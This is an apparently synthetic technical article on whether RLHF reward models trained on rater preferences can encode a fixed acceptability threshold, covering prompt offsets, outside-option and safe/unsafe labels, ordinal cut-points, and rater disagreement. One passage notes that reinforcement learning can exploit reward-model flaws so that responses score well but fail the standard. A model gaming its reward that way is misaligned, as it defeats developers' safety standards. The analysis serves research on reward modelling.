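# Whether reward models trained on rater judgements can hold a fixed standard of quality or safety

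## What a reward model learns from raters, and what a fixed standard would require

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers of language models treat the number as a measure of how good the response is, both when they train a model and when they choose among its outputs. They fit the function to the judgements of raters, who may be people or other AI systems. They use raters because nobody has a formula for a helpful or harmless answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

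Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the usual RLHF procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Second, they collect raters' preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, standard chat-based RLHF data made up the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of Claude 4.

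Developers often want a reward model not only to rank responses but to apply a fixed standard, such as "contains no dangerous instructions", whether a response meets it fully, partly or not at all. But the model learns that standard only from raters' labels, which are often relative, vary between raters, and were collected on different dates.

### The labels

The most common label is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one the rater thought better. Lambert points out that the "chosen" response only has to be judged better than the other and need not be correct. A rater who sees two wrong answers, or two dangerous ones, still marks one as better.

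Which response counts as the loser therefore depends on how developers assemble the pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses a common method in which a trusted judge picks the best of N responses to the same prompt, and the developer pairs it with either a random one of the rest or the worst. The reward model behind *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project to train general-purpose reasoning models, was trained on 82,000 pairs. For some of them, the developers had the stronger of two language models write deliberately bad responses and the weaker one write good responses, because the reward model would otherwise have told the good and bad responses apart too easily.

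A graded preference also records how much better the preferred response is. HelpSteer3, a public dataset that supplied 40,000 of the Nemotron-Cascade pairs, uses a scale from –3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie.

Other labels attach to a single response. A rating places the response on a scale, such as from 1 for incorrect or unhelpful to 5 for excellent. Raters may give several ratings at once, as in the HelpSteer2 dataset, which has separate annotations for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A safe/unsafe label is a single yes-or-no verdict. A rubric item is one criterion from a written list, and the rater judges the response against that criterion alone. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), an AI rater marks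 each item "yes", "part" or "no" and is told to ignore style and fluency unless the item mentions them. A separate prompt is used to get one overall score.

Ratings, safe/unsafe labels and rubric items look more like measurements against a standard than preferences do, but developers often convert them into preferences. UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The pairs show which response was rated higher but not the ratings themselves.

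### From labels to a score

To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A response that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has about a 95% chance.

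In practice the function r is itself a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. Training then goes through the pairs and reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31. Training pushes the two scores towards the rater's order. Developers usually make a single pass through the data, because further passes tend to fit the quirks of particular examples.

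Training usually keeps only the direction of a graded preference and discards its strength. Meta's developers made an exception for Llama 2. They subtracted a margin inside the loss, which trained the reward model to score a response rated 5 further above one rated 2 than above one rated 4. They dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its gains diminished at larger scale.

### How developers use the score

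In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every response that the language model produces during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a run with 512 prompts per batch, eight responses to each prompt and 100,000 batches, which requires about 400 million scores. With a dataset the size of Nemotron-Cascade's, that would be roughly 5,000 scores for every pair that a rater had labelled. Almost all of the training signal is thus extrapolated from the labels. To limit this extrapolation, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from a frozen copy of its starting version.

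Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model. The model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Filtering, usually called rejection sampling, uses the same scores to choose training data. Developers generate ten to thirty or more responses per prompt, keep the best and train the language model to imitate them. They can pick the best responses for each prompt or across all prompts, and Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the top response to each prompt includes one that scores only 0.6. Keeping the five highest scores overall drops that prompt and takes two responses from another. Selecting across all prompts makes sense only if a score of 0.7 on one prompt means the same as 0.7 on another.

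Some newer methods train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the advantage of a separate reward model is that developers can reuse it for reranking or filtering and audit it on its own. Such an audit needs a standard to compare the model against, and there are several candidates.

### The policy, the rater and the score

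The obvious candidate for a fixed standard is the written policy that states it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example; one of its red-line principles is that the company's models should "never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms". When OpenAI announced the first version, it said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers who work on RLHF. Such a policy needs examples to clarify borderline cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document includes short ones, usually a compliant and a violating response to the same hard prompt. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response goes straight to the plan, while the violating one first raises the ethics of starting such a company.

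Raters can apply the same policy differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, treat each rater as a function that labels texts safe or unsafe, and examine why those labels differ. Sometimes a rater has misunderstood the task. Many safety datasets give a user's request and a model's reply a single label, so a rater told to judge the reply may judge the whole exchange. Sometimes the policy is unclear. For example, a ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur. Sometimes raters disagree about what is harmful. The usual remedy, a majority vote, treats all three cases alike, although the first calls for better rater training, the second for clearer wording and the third for a decision about whose view should count. In practice the last two are hard to separate, because clarifying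 a vague rule often means taking a side.

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the scores of two responses and a record of which one the rater preferred, with no reference to the written policy. If raters apply the policy in a way its drafters did not intend, a reward model that predicts their labels perfectly will reproduce the misreading, and high accuracy on held-out labels will not reveal it.

Suppose, for example, that the policy forbids dangerous instructions, and a user asks how to make a poisonous gas from household cleaners. One response gives products, amounts and steps. Another refuses to give a recipe but warns against mixing two named products. A third refuses, explains how to air a room and whom to call after exposure, and offers to help with the cleaning. Under the same policy wording, the recipe is a violation and the safety advice is acceptable. The warning is a borderline case,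 because the same words would help both a careful cleaner and someone who wants the gas.

Safety researchers already grade responses in this way. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of how well language models resist persuasive requests for harmful content, the judge receives the model's safety policy, a request that violates it and the response, and then marks the response on a five-point scale. A cautious or neutral reply that stays within the policy gets 2, partial engagement with the unsafe request gets 3, and full compliance gets 5. A judge could defend either a 2 or a 3 for the warning about cleaners, depending on where it places the policy's limit. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) applies degrees to training, replacing an all-or-nothing rule about refusing with a reward that penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity. Such a penalty still requires some point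 at which a response starts to count as unsafe.

### What holding a standard would take

That point is the acceptability threshold, the score above which a response counts as meeting the standard. If a reward model holds a fixed standard, its threshold must correspond to the same degree of compliance wherever a developer applies it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a small, direct test. Experts picked 100 plainly good responses and 100 plainly poor ones, and a reward model with a scale from 1 to 9 generally scored the good ones above 5 and the poor ones below it. An extra tuning step moved the good responses to between 7 and 9 and the poor ones to between 1 and 3. This is encouraging, but the experts had chosen extreme cases, and a threshold matters most for borderline responses like the warning about cleaners.

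A fixed standard can use a different cut-off for each category of safety, provided that each cut-off keeps the same meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* advises against a single cut-off for all categories, because they differ in how often violations occur and in how serious a missed violation is.

The threshold must also mean the same thing across prompts. If the warning about cleaners and a half-evasive reply to a lock-picking question both score 0.5, they should be about equally acceptable. Filtering by overall score depends on this, as does blocking responses below a certain score. Training on preference pairs does not ensure it, because adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores (a prompt offset) leaves the comparisons within that prompt unchanged.

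Raters also have to share the threshold, or the developer has to know how their thresholds differ. A strict rater and a lenient one could rank the three responses about cleaners in the same order, with the safety advice first and the recipe last, and still disagree about whether the warning is acceptable. This is a difference in severity, which is separate from skill at telling better responses from worse.

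A fixed standard would also require raters to judge consistently over time, since labels for one reward model can accumulate over weeks or months. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which teams use the early weeks for calibration and expect to discard more of the data from them. Meta collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Raters may judge the same item differently in a later batch, a change known as drift, and Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences as an open question in the field. Developers also change the standard on purpose. OpenAI revises its Model Spec as products and safety policies change, so a label that followed the version in force when the rater gave it can be wrong under the current one.

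The last condition is that the threshold still works after the language model has been optimised against it. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score well, and it reinforces any feature that raises the score, including features no rater considered. Since the reward model only approximates what the developer wants, enough optimisation can produce responses that score above the threshold but fail the standard. Correctly sorting the raters' examples therefore doesn't show that the threshold will work on the responses that training produces.

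## What comparisons leave undetermined, and how a threshold can be added

A reward model trained only on preference pairs has no acceptability threshold, because the pairs contain no information about where one would lie. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so this holds however many pairs raters label and however consistent they are. Developers who want a threshold have to collect another kind of label.

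### The prompt offset

Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone. Define a second set of scores, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins is

σ(r′(x, A) − r′(x, B)) = σ([r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The two sets of scores give every pair the same probability and every dataset the same loss, so no number of labels can distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition. The proof assumes that both responses answer the same prompt and that the probability depends only on the difference between their scores. It does not depend on the shape of σ.

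Suppose three responses to a prompt score 2, 1 and −1. Subtracting 3 from each gives −1, −2 and −4. With either set of scores, the best response beats the middle one with probability 0.73, the middle one beats the worst with probability 0.88, and the best beats the worst with probability 0.95. If a response must score above 0 to be acceptable, two responses pass under the first set and none under the second. Raters choosing among three bad answers could produce the same labels as raters choosing among two good ones and a poor one.

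The offset is harmless for some purposes. Best-of-N sampling compares responses to a single prompt, so it picks the same response with or without the offset. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model is also unaffected in the ideal case. The optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where p₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability for that response and β is the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by the total. The offset does matter when the same cut-off is applied to every prompt.

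A trained network still gives every response a score, so it has some offset for every prompt. That offset depends on the network's starting weights, what it learned from other prompts and any penalty on large scores, none of which has much to do with acceptability. Suppose, for simplicity, that each response's score can be adjusted independently and that training penalises the sum of squared scores. Shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so the offset is whatever minimises the penalty, which makes the scores average zero. Under a weak penalty, both sets of scores in the example become roughly 1.3, 0.3 and −1.7. A score of 0 then marks the average of the responses the raters happened to see for that prompt.

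Comparisons between prompts would remove most of this freedom. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows raters to compare responses to different prompts. If a rater compares response A to prompt x₁ with response B to prompt x₂, the probability that A wins depends on c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the label carries information about the two offsets. With enough such comparisons to link all the prompts, only one unknown constant remains for the whole dataset. The paper also argues that these labels would be more accurate, because responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than responses to one prompt, at least if quality follows a bell curve. But a rater would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax, and the written policy may give no guidance on that. The threshold would also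 remain undetermined, since adding 3 to every score in the dataset changes no comparison.

A term that depends only on the context cancels when the model compares scores for whole responses. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that it does not cancel when the model scores individual steps of reasoning. The context then includes the steps written so far, which can differ between the two responses, and the term carries forward into the value of later steps.

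### Letting raters reject every response

The most direct remedy is to let raters answer that none of the responses is acceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) takes this "outside option" from economists' models of choice, where it usually means buying nothing.

A rater sees responses y₁ to y_J and may choose one of them or choose y₀, which means rejecting them all. Each option has a fixed value V plus a random error, and the rater takes the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a fixed spread), the probability of choosing option i takes a form known as the multinomial logit:

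P(choose yᵢ) = exp(V(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(V(x, yⱼ)), where j runs from 0 to J

With two responses and no outside option, this is the Bradley–Terry model. As before, adding a constant to every V changes nothing, so the developer is free to choose the constant. Rho and Lee choose it so that rejecting everything scores exactly 0, by defining R(x, y) = V(x, y) − V(x, y₀). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(V(x, y₀)) then gives

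P(choose yᵢ) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ))), where j now runs from 1 to J

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ)))

Dividing the upper line by the lower one and taking the logarithm leaves

R(x, yᵢ) = log [P(choose yᵢ) / P(reject all)]

The score is therefore the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting the whole set, and a developer can estimate it by counting raters' choices. The score is positive when raters choose the response more often than they reject the whole set.

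The outside option distinguishes the two cases that preference pairs could not. If raters see only the two better responses from the earlier example, they reject both with probability 1/(1 + e² + e) = 0.09 when the scores are 2 and 1, and with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.67 when the scores are −1 and −2. In both cases, 73% of the raters who choose a response choose the better one.

This method adds a separate threshold for each prompt. Rho and Lee call the value of rejecting every response C(x), and they expect it to vary because a rater will probably demand more of an answer to a factual question than of a piece of creative writing. They do not estimate C(x) separately, so the model learns only how far each response lies above or below it. Scores from different prompts can still be compared as estimates of how many raters would accept a response. If the warning about cleaners and the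 half-evasive reply about lock-picking both score 0.5, about 62% of raters would accept each one when they see it alone. But raters may have been more demanding on one prompt than on the other, and a developer who wants every prompt held to the same written policy cannot tell from the scores whether they were.

The derivation also assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose a response scores exactly 0, so raters who see it alone reject it half the time. If a near-copy appears beside it, the formula predicts that raters will reject both only a third of the time. But raters who dislike a response will dislike its copy too. If they still reject the pair half the time, fitting the model lowers both scores to −log 2, or about −0.69, and the borderline response now counts as unacceptable. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation when all the responses answer one prompt, but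 concede that sets of closely related options would need a richer model of the errors. Several samples from one language model can be close paraphrases, so the problem could be common.

Rejecting both responses is also different from being unable to choose between them. *DPO Unchained* (2025) includes abstention in its model of choice and treats it as a sign that two options are hard to compare, whereas choosing an outside option means that neither response reaches a minimum. A rater might abstain when both answers are excellent. If the labelling form has a single "neither" button for both situations, the estimated threshold will be too high.

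A developer can also move the zero by accident. Rejections may be much more common than choices of any one response, and machine learning practitioners often rebalance uneven data before training. Let Q(i) be the share of ratings in which raters chose option i, and H(i) the share after rebalancing. Rho and Lee, drawing on a 1977 result by the econometricians Manski and Lerman, give the score that the model then learns:

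R′(x, yᵢ) = R(x, yᵢ) + log(H(i)/Q(i)) − log(H(0)/Q(0))

Suppose raters see two responses at a time, reject both in 60% of cases and choose each position in 20%. The developer then rebalances the data so that each outcome makes up a third. This raises every score by log(0.333/0.2) − log(0.333/0.6) = log 3, or about 1.1, so a response that should score −1 now scores 0.1 and passes. Because every score rises by the same amount, no test of ranking accuracy would reveal the error. A developer who kept a record of the original shares could in principle subtract the 1.1, but Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing.

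The formula also covers discarded labels. Rho and Lee note that raters for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could answer that neither response was valid, and that the developers excluded those examples before training. Excluding them removed the information these answers gave about a threshold. In the formula, this sets H(0) to zero, which makes the correction infinite.

### Safe and unsafe labels as comparisons with a borderline response

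Raters can instead judge each response against a safety rule. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. The researchers used the harmlessness labels to train a cost model, a reward model with the sign reversed, so a higher cost C means a more harmful response.

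For a pair in which raters judged one response more harmful than the other, the loss is

loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(less harmful))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the safety labels of the two responses, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which does not determine the prompt offset. Dai and colleagues show that the other two terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons, although they look like a separate classification task.

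Each safe/unsafe label works as one more comparison, between the labelled response y and an imaginary response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has cost 0. If y is unsafe, it is more harmful than y₀, and the Bradley–Terry probability of that outcome is σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y)). Since s = +1 for an unsafe response, this equals σ(s · C(y)). If y is safe, it is less harmful than y₀, which has probability σ(0 − C(y)) = σ(−C(y)). Since s = −1 for a safe response, this also equals σ(s · C(y)).

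In the cleaners example, costs of 3 for the poisonous gas recipe and 1 for the safety advice put the two responses in the right order, and so do costs of 1 and −1. The Bradley–Terry term is 0.13 in both cases. Raters marked the recipe unsafe and the advice safe, so the label terms add 1.36 to the loss with the first pair of costs but only 0.63 with the second. Training therefore pushes the cost of the advice below zero. If both responses in a pair are unsafe, such as a full recipe and a partial one, the label terms push both costs above zero while the comparison term keeps them in order.

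The safe/unsafe term is the outside-option formula for a rater who sees one response, because with J = 1 the probability of acceptance is exp(R)/(1 + exp(R)) = σ(R). But a rater who rejects every response applies a private idea of what is good enough, while Dai and colleagues' workers applied a list of harms. Their zero point is closer to a written policy, to the extent that the workers read the list in the same way.

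The derivation assumes that the same threshold applies to every prompt and rater. It also assumes that judgements of whether a response is unsafe are as noisy as judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. A cost of 1 must mean that 73% of raters would call the response unsafe, and a cost gap of 1 between two responses must mean that 73% would call the higher-cost one more harmful. But raters might agree almost completely about which responses are unsafe and still be unsure which of two unsafe responses is worse. No single scale would then fit both kinds of judgement, and the fitted costs would be a compromise.

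Dai and colleagues use the zero as a limit in training. Their initial goal is for every response to have a cost of at most 0, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limit the average cost instead. The average must stay below −d, where d is a margin the developer sets. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so a limit with a small margin would still permit one seriously harmful response in every ten.

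### Cut-points between grades

Safe/unsafe labels need one border. A rating scale with K grades needs K − 1 of them, and a statistical method called ordinal regression learns these borders, or cut-points, together with the scores. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the standard version before adapting it. If a response has score s and the cut-points are ζ₁ < ζ₂ < … in ascending order, then

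P(grade k or lower) = σ(ζₖ − s)

The probability of exactly grade k is the probability of grade k or lower minus the probability of grade k − 1 or lower. Suppose the grades are "violation", "borderline" and "acceptable", with cut-points at −1 and 1. For a response that scores 0, the probabilities of the three grades are 27%, 46% and 27%. For a response that scores 2, they are 5%, 22% and 73%.

Adding a constant to every score and every cut-point changes none of these probabilities, so the developer has to fix one cut-point, usually at 0. The grades then determine the scores, with no prompt offset left over, provided that the cut-points are the same for all prompts. If each prompt could have its own cut-points, adding c(x) to that prompt's scores and cut-points would again leave the probabilities unchanged. Cut-points can also differ between raters. A strict rater has higher cut-points than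 a lenient one, and a model with a single set has to fit something in between.

Graded preferences use the same mathematics, but Afsharrad and colleagues apply the cut-points to the difference between two scores, r(x, A) − r(x, B), because the rater graded the comparison, not the individual responses. HelpSteer3's seven grades need six cut-points, which separate "slightly better" from "better" and so on. Scores of 2 and 0.5 differ by the same amount as scores of −1 and −2.5, so the model would predict the same grades for both pairs, and none of the cut-points separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

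Two of their theorems describe what such data can determine. The first is that if swapping the two responses merely reverses the grade, the cut-points must be symmetrical around zero, which halves the number to learn. This assumes that raters are as ready to call a response much worse as to call it much better. In their benchmarks the symmetrical version usually scored higher, which suggests that the assumption is reasonable for these raters.

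The second theorem is about the unit of measurement. If some solution places every training example inside the interval that matches its grade, multiplying all the scores and cut-points by any number above 1 lowers the loss further, so there is no finite best solution. Afsharrad and colleagues fix this with a penalty on large cut-points. The penalty helps to set the size of a unit, so a gap of 2 under one penalty need not mean the same as a gap of 2 under another. In one of their headline results, the average gap when their model ranked a pair wrongly was 0.5 points, against 3.8 for a standard Bradley–Terry model. They read this as better calibration, and some of it probably is, but part of the drop could come from scores that are smaller overall.

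They also moved training labels by one grade to imitate miscalibrated raters. Even when they moved every label, accuracy on a standard ranking benchmark was between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for clean labels, because the learned cut-points adjusted to the change. This helps anyone who needs only a ranking, but it also means that a developer could not tell from a ranking benchmark that the raters' grades had all moved.

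Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, read graded preferences as probabilities instead of intervals. They propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. If Z is that number and Δ is the difference in scores, the loss is

loss = −Z · log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−Δ)

When a rater's grade Z is 0.75, the loss is smallest when the difference between the two scores, Δ, is log 3, or about 1.1. For a tie, Z is 0.5 and the two scores should be equal, however good or bad both responses are. Liu and colleagues assume only that raters' grades are right on average, so that the mean of Z for a pair equals the true share of people who prefer the first response. Under this assumption, they prove that every grading scale, from two options to a continuous one, leads to the same loss once data are unlimited. Finer scales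 reach the same answer with fewer labels, so a finer scale for comparisons cannot supply a threshold that two-option comparisons lack.

A developer can also fix the scale in advance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. When the model is trained on preference pairs alone, training moves the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, so the better of two dangerous answers moves up the scale just as the better of two good ones does. To counter this, an extra tuning step uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" on individual responses to keep each response within the part of the scale for its label, while preferences still order responses within that part. Only some of the training pairs need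 these labels. The developer now chooses the borders between the parts, but the method assumes that raters agree on what "bad" means.

### Raters who hold different standards

All the models so far give each response one score, as though raters disagreed only by chance. If one rater is stricter than another by the same amount on every response, the difference cancels in comparisons, just as the prompt offset does, so comparisons cannot reveal it. Rejections and safe/unsafe labels, however, depend on how strict the raters are. If 60% of raters call the warning about cleaners unsafe, safe/unsafe labels alone give it a cost of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Hiring more lenient raters could bring the cost below zero without any change to the policy.

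Comparisons cause problems when raters rank the responses differently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this disagreement as a case of "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a label but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instruction they followed. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by the average share of head-to-head contests they win.

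The proof is short. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer a to b. The loss is smallest when its slope with respect to every score is zero, which requires, for each response a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), where both sums run over all the other responses b

The left side is the number of contests the model predicts a will win if it meets every other response once, and the right side is the average number it wins in the data. Adding ½ to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself, turns the left side into Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all the responses, including a. This sum is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response that wins more contests must have a higher score.

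The theorem assumes a finite list of responses, pairs drawn uniformly at random, unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. It does not assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it applies when raters hold different standards.

Suppose raters compare three responses about the cleaners. A is the warning that names two products, B is the advice on airing the room and whom to call, and C is a flat refusal. Lenient raters, who make up 60%, find the warning most useful and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% think that naming the products breaks the policy and rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, an average of 1.2 wins. Response B beats A in 40% and C in all of them, an average of 1.4. Response C averages only 0.4, so the pooled model ranks B first.

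If the developer instead replaces each pair's labels with the majority's choice, A beats both others and comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer can compute majority winners from the same shares, so Borda count results from the usual training method, not the data. However, majority labels need several raters per pair and can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

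Solving the equations for the pooled model gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but only 40% of raters preferred B. Adding a threshold leads to a worse error. The lenient raters found all three responses acceptable, and a cut-off of −2 would reproduce that judgement. The strict raters found B and C acceptable but not A, and no cut-off can reproduce that because A scores between B and C. Any cut-off that blocks A also blocks C, which no rater thought unsafe.

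The result also depends on options that seem irrelevant. Lenient raters who wanted the warning to win could falsely rank the advice below the refusal. The advice would then average 0.8 wins, the refusal 1.0 and the warning 1.2, so the warning would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is well known for creating this incentive to misreport.

Even when raters are honest, the order can depend on which responses they see. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each response appears in the data. In the cleaners example, A and B tie if raters compare them twice as often as either of the other pairs, and A comes first if the ratio is any higher. If A and B are equally common, A comes first when fewer than a fifth of the sampled responses are refusals.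 A developer who collected new labels on responses from a language model that rarely refuses could therefore reverse the order of A and B, with the same raters and the same policy.

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of links between voting theory and machine learning, reward models inherit a known defect of Borda count, which can fail to pick a response that wins every head-to-head contest. The survey also reports an objection to the analogy with voting, that elections have a fixed list of candidates while a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as developers collect data. In a real dataset, many responses appear in only one pair, and a network estimates the missing comparisons by generalising. The theorem describes what training tends towards under ideal conditions, not exactly how any particular model will behave.

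Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled comparisons rank responses by their average value if the differences between raters are random noise, independent and with the same distribution for every response. Differences over policy are unlikely to meet this condition, since they concentrate on borderline responses. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps students with college applications, and most of its users come from richer families who would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Pooled comparisons favour leaving out the information about grants, although including it bothers the majority only a little and helps the minority a great deal.

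Comparisons alone cannot always show which response is better on average, however they are used. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, so it is better than A on average. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it is worse on average. Raters in both populations split evenly between A and B, so any method that uses only their choices must give the same answer for both.

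Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt (one written to get round a model's safety training) above a safe reply. The rate was 52% after training on helpfulness labels, 4% after harmlessness labels and 25% after both. It fell to 13% for a version trained on both that learned a range of possible scores for each response and used the low end of that range.

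The researchers had made the conflict sharper than it was in the original data. Most of the original harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke harmful answers, and a model trained on the combined data learned to tell from the prompt which standard applied. They therefore had another language model relabel half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. Their figures show what happens when the prompt doesn't indicate which standard the rater used, as when two raters read the same policy differently.

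## Experiments that train an explicit acceptability threshold

Safe/unsafe labels and an option to reject every response each make a reward score of zero an acceptability threshold, at least for the responses that raters saw. Developers need that threshold to hold for new prompts and responses too, and several research groups have measured whether it does.

### Where the zero falls on new responses

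Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF in three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. In each round the model wrote three to six responses per prompt, crowdworkers labelled them, and the researchers trained a new cost model for harm and a new reward model for helpfulness. From the second round, they added prompts that testers had written to provoke harmful answers.

The cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the same side of zero as the crowdworkers did in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The provocative prompts probably explain the fall, though Dai and colleagues did not isolate the prompts' effect. A single cost model trained on data from all three rounds reached 85.8%, but it ranked only 70.4% of pairs by harm in the same order as the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety in 66.5% of cases and on helpfulness in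 69.0%. When they were asked for one overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.7%.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) re-tested the original cost model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data. The paper compared it with a new cost model trained on the Safe RLHF training data using only safe/unsafe labels, without comparisons between responses.

| Cost model | 466 responses labelled safe | 534 responses labelled unsafe |
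|---|---|---|
| Original Safe RLHF | 44 right, 422 wrong | 534 right, 0 wrong |
| Pandit and colleagues | 444 right, 22 wrong | 526 right, 8 wrong |

The original cost model was right on 57.8% of the examples and the newer one on 97.0%. A model that labelled every example unsafe would have been right on 53.4%.

The original cost model could produce a result like this and still rank responses well. Suppose a cost model spreads safe responses evenly between −3 and −1 and unsafe ones between 1 and 3. If every cost then rises by 2.8, the safe responses lie between −0.2 and 1.8, and only a tenth of them pass. Every unsafe response still has a higher cost than every safe one, so a developer could repair the model by moving the cut-off to 2.5. Pandit and colleagues report this test only at a cut-off of zero, so their counts cannot distinguish a misplaced zero from a cost model that fails to separate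 the two groups.

The 57.8% is also hard to reconcile with the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues reported. Pandit and colleagues do not name the version of the cost model when they describe the test. A different version or input format could shift all the scores.

Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons in the training loss. With K responses to a prompt there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K safety labels, so they argue that the pressure to rank responses overwhelms the labels. In their worked example, five responses are enough to push a safe response to a cost of 0.1. But the example counts each label once, whereas Dai and colleagues' loss includes the labels of both responses in every pair. A response's label therefore counts as often as its comparisons do. Take the same example, in which a safe response with cost C is always the more harmful of a pair and the other response has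 a fixed cost of −0.9. For each pair, the terms that involve C are

−log σ(C + 0.9) − log σ(−C)

Their sum is smallest at C = −0.45, and adding more such pairs does not move the minimum. The comparisons raise the cost above where the label alone would put it, but it stays below zero, on the safe side. The paper's explanation therefore does not account for the 422 errors.

Other results in the paper also suggest that the original zero is too strict. The XSTest benchmark includes 250 harmless requests containing words that look alarming. Pandit and colleagues had both cost models judge the Safe RLHF language model's responses to these requests. The original cost model was right on 18 and their own on 225, while human judges scored 221 on the same measure. In another case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the original cost model gave a cost of 0.80 to a response that said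 only that this takes a lockpick and suggested a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors to keywords. If an alarming word in a prompt raises the cost of every response to it, the effect is a prompt offset.

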